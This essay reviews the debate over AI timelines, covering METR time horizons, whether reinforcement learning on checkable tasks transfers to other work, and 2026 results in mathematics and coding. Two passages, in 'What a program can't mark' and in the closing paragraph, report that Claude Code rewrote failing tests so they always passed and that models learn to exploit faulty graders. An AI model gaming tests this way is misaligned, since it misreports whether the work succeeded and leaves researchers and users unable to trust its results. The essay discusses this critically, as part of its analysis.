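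### METR's time horizons

METR published the measure that both sides came to use two weeks after *A Bear Case*. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to several hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks, had AI models from 2019 onwards attempt them, and fitted a curve for each model:

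*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the model may finish much faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a horizon of about an hour. For 80% success, its horizon was about 15 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

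Ruthenis had objected to METR's tasks before this study came out. He had suspected that any such benchmark would overstate the models' abilities, perhaps because the solutions were in their training data or the instructions revealed too much. After looking at METR's tasks, he decided they were too clean, with a tidy environment, little room for error, and a right solution that was also the easiest path. Kwa and colleagues partly confirmed this when they rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones. But models had improved at about the same rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks, so the objection casts more doubt on the length of the horizon than on the trend. Even METR's messiest tasks, though, were much tidier than a year's work inside a company.

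METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR estimates that the current pace is faster, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Under the old seven-month trend, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours. Taken at face value, the growth also exceeded the sceptic's sixteenfold limit in less than two years.

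The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of METR tasks with checkable answers, so the starting and ending figures in the calculation come from different tests. If the new figure is more than about 1.7 times too high (27/16), growth has stayed below sixteenfold, and the sceptic's prediction, which runs until spring 2027, has not yet failed. It is safer to conclude that growth has been faster than the old trend, since the horizon would still be nine hours if the figure were three times too high. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, though this doesn't give a time horizon for messy work.

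Ruthenis's claim about computation is harder to judge, because METR's trend relates horizons to dates instead. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to the data listed with 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* At that rate, capacity would have grown about sevenfold in the 20 months in which horizons grew 27-fold. This is only weak evidence against Ruthenis, because the more relevant figure is how much computation a developer uses to train one model, especially for reinforcement learning. That amount started out so small that it could grow much faster than the world's stock of chips. The results refute his expectation that horizons would lengthen only slightly, but they don't show whether each doubling takes more computation than the last. If it does, the limit on spending that Nesov expected around 2030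 matters more.

### Software and games

One of Ruthenis's tests was whether agents could build a very large program for a new problem without human help. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes the closest example. Sumner moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

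This is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's claim in March 2025 that software agents break down once a program becomes complex enough. But it does not meet his test, because a person supervised the work and the old program already specified what the new one should do. Ruthenis had named translation between programming languages as a task with a goal precise enough for reinforcement learning to help. A large new program built from a loose description would be stronger evidence.

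In 2025 Ruthenis ruled out agents of broad scope, but by 2026 he found it plausible that current methods would produce fairly general researchers and engineers, although he did not expect them to work much faster than people. He still thought the models lacked competence at long-term strategy and at keeping themselves on track, and that training in simulated contests would teach only part of these skills. A reader pointed to OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of agents working in parallel had to stay coordinated to produce that result, which is a kind of long-horizon agency, although the problem had a precisely stated goal.

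The outcome for games is less clear. Another commenter reconstructed the odds Ruthenis gave of a model playing games like Pokémon competently in 2025 without training for them. The calculation used an 80% chance that the bear case was right, a 5% chance of success if it was, and an 80% chance of success if it wasn't, for a total of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. A related prediction market, which allowed training on other kinds of game, stood at 30%.

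Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but with a lot of help from a program that an independent engineer had built to read the game's memory and give the model a map. Neither this nor Claude Opus 4.7's success a year later settles the prediction, because the internet is full of Pokémon guides and developers don't disclose everything they train on. Ruthenis had said that a game released after the model's training data ended would be a harder and better test. His other version of the test was for OpenAI's o4, but the company released only the smaller o4-mini before moving on to GPT-5.

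### Forecasts after March 2025

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One co-author said there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly, and that their median forecast was in the early 2030s, but many readers took the title as a prediction.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled in January 2026 that forecasts had lengthened in the second half of 2025 until they were longer than before reasoning models appeared. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's forecast was around 2030. But METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, slightly ahead of the seven-month doubling trend. Kokotajlo and his sceptical opponent had agreed to watch that trend, and on that evidence alone there was little reason to lengthen forecasts.

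Forecasts shortened again during 2026, and the evidence people looked for changed too. In an essay on the reading list for the 80,000 Hours episode, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's employees four times as productive. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the author with the shortest timelines had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

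Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Tsvi had already answered this kind of evidence in 2025, arguing that working three times faster does little good if the work won't lead to AGI. Ruthenis made much the same argument in 2026, saying that automated researchers would improve models in the ways people already do, and would reach AGI only if those ways lead there. This argument is weaker against AI that can replace the best researchers, since those researchers are the people most likely to find a different approach.

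## Whether training on checkable tasks improves other work

By March 2025 most new gains came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Both sides accepted that it worked for contest mathematics and programming puzzles, but they disagreed about transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks a model has not trained on. Ruthenis expected little transfer. He thought the method would make language models reliable tools in particular settings, and that they would fail elsewhere. He thought longer chains of thought, or rewards assigned by another AI, might help with less checkable work, but he expected only a fixed amount of improvement.

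### What a program can't mark

A reader of *A Bear Case* objected that most of mathematics and software engineering is easy to check, and that competent AI engineers would speed up AI research enough to overcome the remaining problems. Ruthenis replied that much less of this work is checkable than it seems. He said a program can check whether a proof establishes a given statement, but not whether the statement was worth proving or which sub-problem deserves attention. He concluded that without transfer from checkable tasks to other work, models would settle conjectures already stated in full, but would not come up with useful ones or manage open-ended requests, such as finding the best practical algorithm that approximates a given one.

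He made the same argument about software. A program can check whether code passes a set of tests. But someone who asks for a program in ordinary words wants it to behave sensibly in cases they didn't mention, and a model can foresee those cases only if it understands the user and the setting. A model can also cheat on tests, and programmers were complaining that Claude Code sometimes rewrote a failing test so that it always passed. If a research assistant did this, the researcher couldn't trust its results, because a positive one might be rigged and a negative one might come from a bug.

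Kokotajlo answered that long, hard problems indirectly teach skills that nobody can measure. A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. A model that practises proving a list of simple lemmas learns little about which lemmas are useful, since somebody else chose them. But to prove a theorem that takes months of exploration, the model has to choose its own. Although the program checks only the final proof, training reinforces everything in the successful attempt, including the choice of lemmas.

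### The sampling objection

Ruthenis found this plausible but saw a problem. Training has nothing to reinforce unless some attempts succeed, and a model that chooses lemmas badly will almost never prove a theorem that needs many good choices. Suppose a proof needs 20 right choices and the model makes each with probability 0.5. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the probability is 0.9, an attempt succeeds about 12% of the time, and a group of sixteen attempts will contain at least one success 87% of the time. The model therefore learns hardly at all until it is already good at choosing lemmas, and then learns quickly. Ruthenis imagined a million attempts of a million tokens each, or a trillion tokens in total, for one good answer.

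He thought DeepSeek had met the same problem with tree search, which it tried for R1 and then abandoned. Tree search explores several continuations at each step and concentrates on the promising ones. Two options at each of 20 steps give about a million paths, and a model writing text has far more than two options per step.

The usual remedy is a curriculum that starts with short problems and gradually makes them harder. The table gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, based on how many right choices the problem requires and how likely the model is to make each one.

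| Right choices needed | 0.5 each | 0.75 each | 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 24% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 12% |

A model that gets each choice right with probability 0.5 can't learn from the 20-choice problems, but it solves a 5-choice problem about once in 32 attempts. If practice on those raises the probability to 0.75, the model can start on 10-choice problems, and if practice on those raises it to 0.9, the model can start on the 20-choice problems. Kokotajlo's plan of steadily doubling the length of training problems works this way.

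The calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a wrong choice, which makes the objection look stronger than it is. Reasoning models do notice mistakes and go back. A model that chooses correctly 50% of the time but corrects half its errors is effectively right 75% of the time, which makes it more than 3,000 times as likely to solve a 20-choice problem. But the curriculum has to keep reducing the error rate as problems get longer. To keep succeeding 12% of the time when the number of choices rises from 20 to 100, a model must cut its uncorrected errors from 10% of choices to about 2%.

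Ruthenis had a deeper reason to expect the curriculum to fail. He thought models represent a problem with overlapping memorised templates, whereas a really complicated problem requires a compact understanding built from first principles. The table treats a long problem as a series of short ones, but in his view practice on short problems would never require that understanding. He thought models would have almost no chance, or none, of producing an attempt that used it, so they could not learn it by chance during training.

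### Teaching and eliciting

A commenter who disagreed cited *Large Language Monkeys*, which tested how models perform when they get many attempts at each problem. Even a model with only 70 million parameters, tiny by 2025 standards, did surprisingly well on a set of competition mathematics problems when it needed only one success in 10,000 attempts. The commenter concluded that models have abilities far beyond their apparent level, hidden but within reach, and that progressively harder checkable questions could draw them out. Some of the successes may have been luck, because the answers to such problems are often short and 10,000 guesses will hit a few. Still, the result weakens the claim that a model has no chance of producing a useful attempt.

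The same commenter relied on *s1*, which used about a thousand worked examples to train an ordinary model to produce long chains of thought. A thousand examples seem too few to teach a new way of thinking, so the commenter inferred that reinforcement learning had mostly elicited an existing ability instead of teaching it. The trained model tries possibilities one after another and, when it reaches a dead end, spends less time on similar ones. It also gains much more accuracy per token than an ordinary model does by answering many times and taking the most common answer. Adding the word "Wait" to the end of an ordinary model's reasoning does not produce the same steady improvement.

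Ruthenis cited a similar paper, *LIMO*, to support the opposite conclusion. He argued that if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities that a model already has, it can't change how the model fundamentally works, whatever the curriculum. The two agreed on the mechanism but disagreed about how much ability pretraining had given models for reinforcement learning to elicit. *s1* and *LIMO* can't settle that disagreement, because eliciting one ability doesn't show what others a model has.

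The distinction between teaching and eliciting is also not sharp enough to support the argument. The model in the table that makes each choice correctly half the time already solves a 20-choice problem about once in a million attempts. Training that raises its accuracy to 0.9 per choice makes success over 100,000 times as likely. This could be called elicitation, but before training the model succeeded too rarely for anyone to use the ability.

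### How much more training buys

The method may cost too much even if it can improve a model greatly. One commenter pointed out in March 2025 that people might have to write the training tasks by hand, and that a model can train on a limited supply of tasks for only so long before it stops improving. There might be no useful way to spend even $100 million on this training.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate how much more computation improves a model's scores. When o1 used 100 times as much computation to think, its score on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. The same increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much training. A later chart that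 included o3 fits this fairly well, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also argued that most of the first reasoning models' gains came from using much longer chains of thought, and that they improved less when the length stayed the same.

Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If it takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, ten times more of it raises total training computation from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, a 5.5-fold increase. xAI's chart suggested that it had reached parity with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, and concluded that developers had nearly exhausted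 the gains they could get this way with little added computation.

Reinforcement learning was still producing gains eleven months later. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model built from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition added more and raised the model's score on the company's own benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1, from 44.2% to 50.0%. The model also gained between four and six points on three other coding benchmarks. Cognition reports that it improved at every cost level, so longer thinking can't be the only explanation. A gain of this size is compatible with Ord's rates, but it counts against the idea that developers had nearly exhausted the method. The training curves behind Ord's estimate also cover only OpenAI's models on one mathematics contest, so they can't show what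 better tasks, better algorithms or a better base model would add.

The large mathematical results of 2026 fit Ord's account of where the gains come from better than his expectation of slower progress. Some used enormous amounts of thinking. For example, thousands of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Mathematics in 2026

Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and didn't consider it very difficult, so success there would not have been evidence against his view. But he doubted that the method would extend to the Millennium Prize Problems.

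One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several separate proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

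Few people expected this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast just before the announcement was 2035. It also quotes LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to work on anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, AI could speed up its own development even if training on checkable tasks does little to improve other work. But this would apply only to the parts of AI research that developers can test, such as whether a change makes training faster; choosing a research direction is harder to test.

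The proof is good evidence for Kokotajlo's argument about lemmas only if Claude made some of the important choices, which it seems to have done. Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right comparison, but that Claude then far outpaced him. For example, Claude suggested how many copies of one particular construction to chain together in the argument. A program could check only the finished proof, not that suggestion when Claude made it.

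Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) provides a smaller example with less human guidance. It is the transcript of a Claude agent that worked for three and a half hours in August on the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Another instance of Claude had told it to develop a particular idea. The agent found that the idea did not work, then reached a result by using the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of an attempt to settle the hypothesis. The transcript shows that an agent can change direction well, but not how often it does, because companies are more likely to publish successes than failures.

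Claude was much worse at explaining the Riemann proof. Alpöge produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began by noting that a number other than one half is either larger or smaller than one half. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is the gap Ruthenis described, since a checker can certify a proof that gives nobody any insight. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument quickly, and it would be useful to know how much of that work AI does.

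The result on matrix multiplication is harder to reconcile with Ruthenis's view than the Riemann proof. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest number *ω* for which a computer can multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^*ω* steps. The school method takes *n*³ steps, and *ω* had long been conjectured to be 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that *ω* is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release included a partial machine-checked proof. OpenAI had published the method that achieves 9/4 in October, and by the 27th *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had explained it for other researchers. Everyone knew which statement to prove for the Riemann hypothesis, but here a person or a model first had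 to find the right exponent, against the common expectation. Finding the best possible algorithm is also close to Ruthenis's own example of a request that models would fail.

AI agents have shown a similar ability in more routine research. For the FrontierCS 2 benchmark, researchers at Berkeley took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and gave AI agents five hours to write better code without using the internet. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 28. The agents had to find a good method, but people had already chosen the problem and a way to measure success.

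### Work that is harder to check

Cognition designed FrontierCode to grade qualities of code that ordinary tests miss. More than 20 maintainers of open-source software built its 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover style, the quality of the model's own tests, and whether the model left unrelated code alone. A solution scores zero if it has a fault that would make the maintainer refuse it.

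Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Six models that had scored within eight points of each other on the previous version were much further apart on the new one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
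| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2, which Cognition had trained specially for coding, lost more than half its score. A sceptic could reasonably see this as a narrow gain that disappeared when the tasks changed, although three general-purpose models lost almost as much. The top two models kept about four fifths of their scores, so some models have skills that carry over to larger and stricter tasks, but the benchmark can't show how they acquired them. Cognition still finds that models struggle to work out what a user wants and to respect unstated constraints. Ruthenis had named much the same weaknesses 19 months earlier.

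OpenAI's reports on its own staff give a similar picture of research. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that agents could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. That division of work doesn't prove that the agents lacked judgement, since OpenAI also has safety reasons to keep people in charge. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it estimated that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

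The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Difficulty evidently matters as well as checkability. Tests can catch many faults in code, while monitoring a run takes some judgement, so checkability alone might have produced the opposite result. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the rise since March could come from better choices.

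These results don't show whether a skill transferred from checkable tasks or was trained directly. A model that writes more maintainable code in 2026 may have learned this from mathematics and unit tests, or its developer may have rewarded maintainable code. One reader had asked Ruthenis why developers couldn't make every field checkable, for example by training agency with competitive games, where a program can always determine the winner. A developer can also write a list of criteria like FrontierCode's, have a second model grade each attempt against it, and use the grade as the reward. R1's training had already gone beyond checkable tasks, so its skill at writing is no evidence of transfer from mathematics.

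In a clean test, experimenters would train a copy of one base model only on checkable tasks in, say, mathematics. Experts who didn't know which model was which would then compare the copy with the original on work from other fields, such as research proposals or legal advice. The experimenters would also give the original model many attempts at each task, to see whether the training had taught the copy an ability or only elicited one it already had. Comparing the leading models of 2026 can't replace this test, because developers don't disclose everything they train on and each new model usually differs from the last in several ways at once.

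Transfer matters to AGI forecasts largely because it affects how much work developers must put into building training tasks. If transfer is strong, they can keep training on math and coding problems that are easy to produce, and other skills will improve too. If it is weak, they need new tasks and graders for each kind of work. The maintainers spent over 6,000 hours on FrontierCode's 150 tasks, and training would need many more. AI can probably write some of them, but a model trained with a faulty grader learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, just as Claude Code learned to pass tests by rewriting them.
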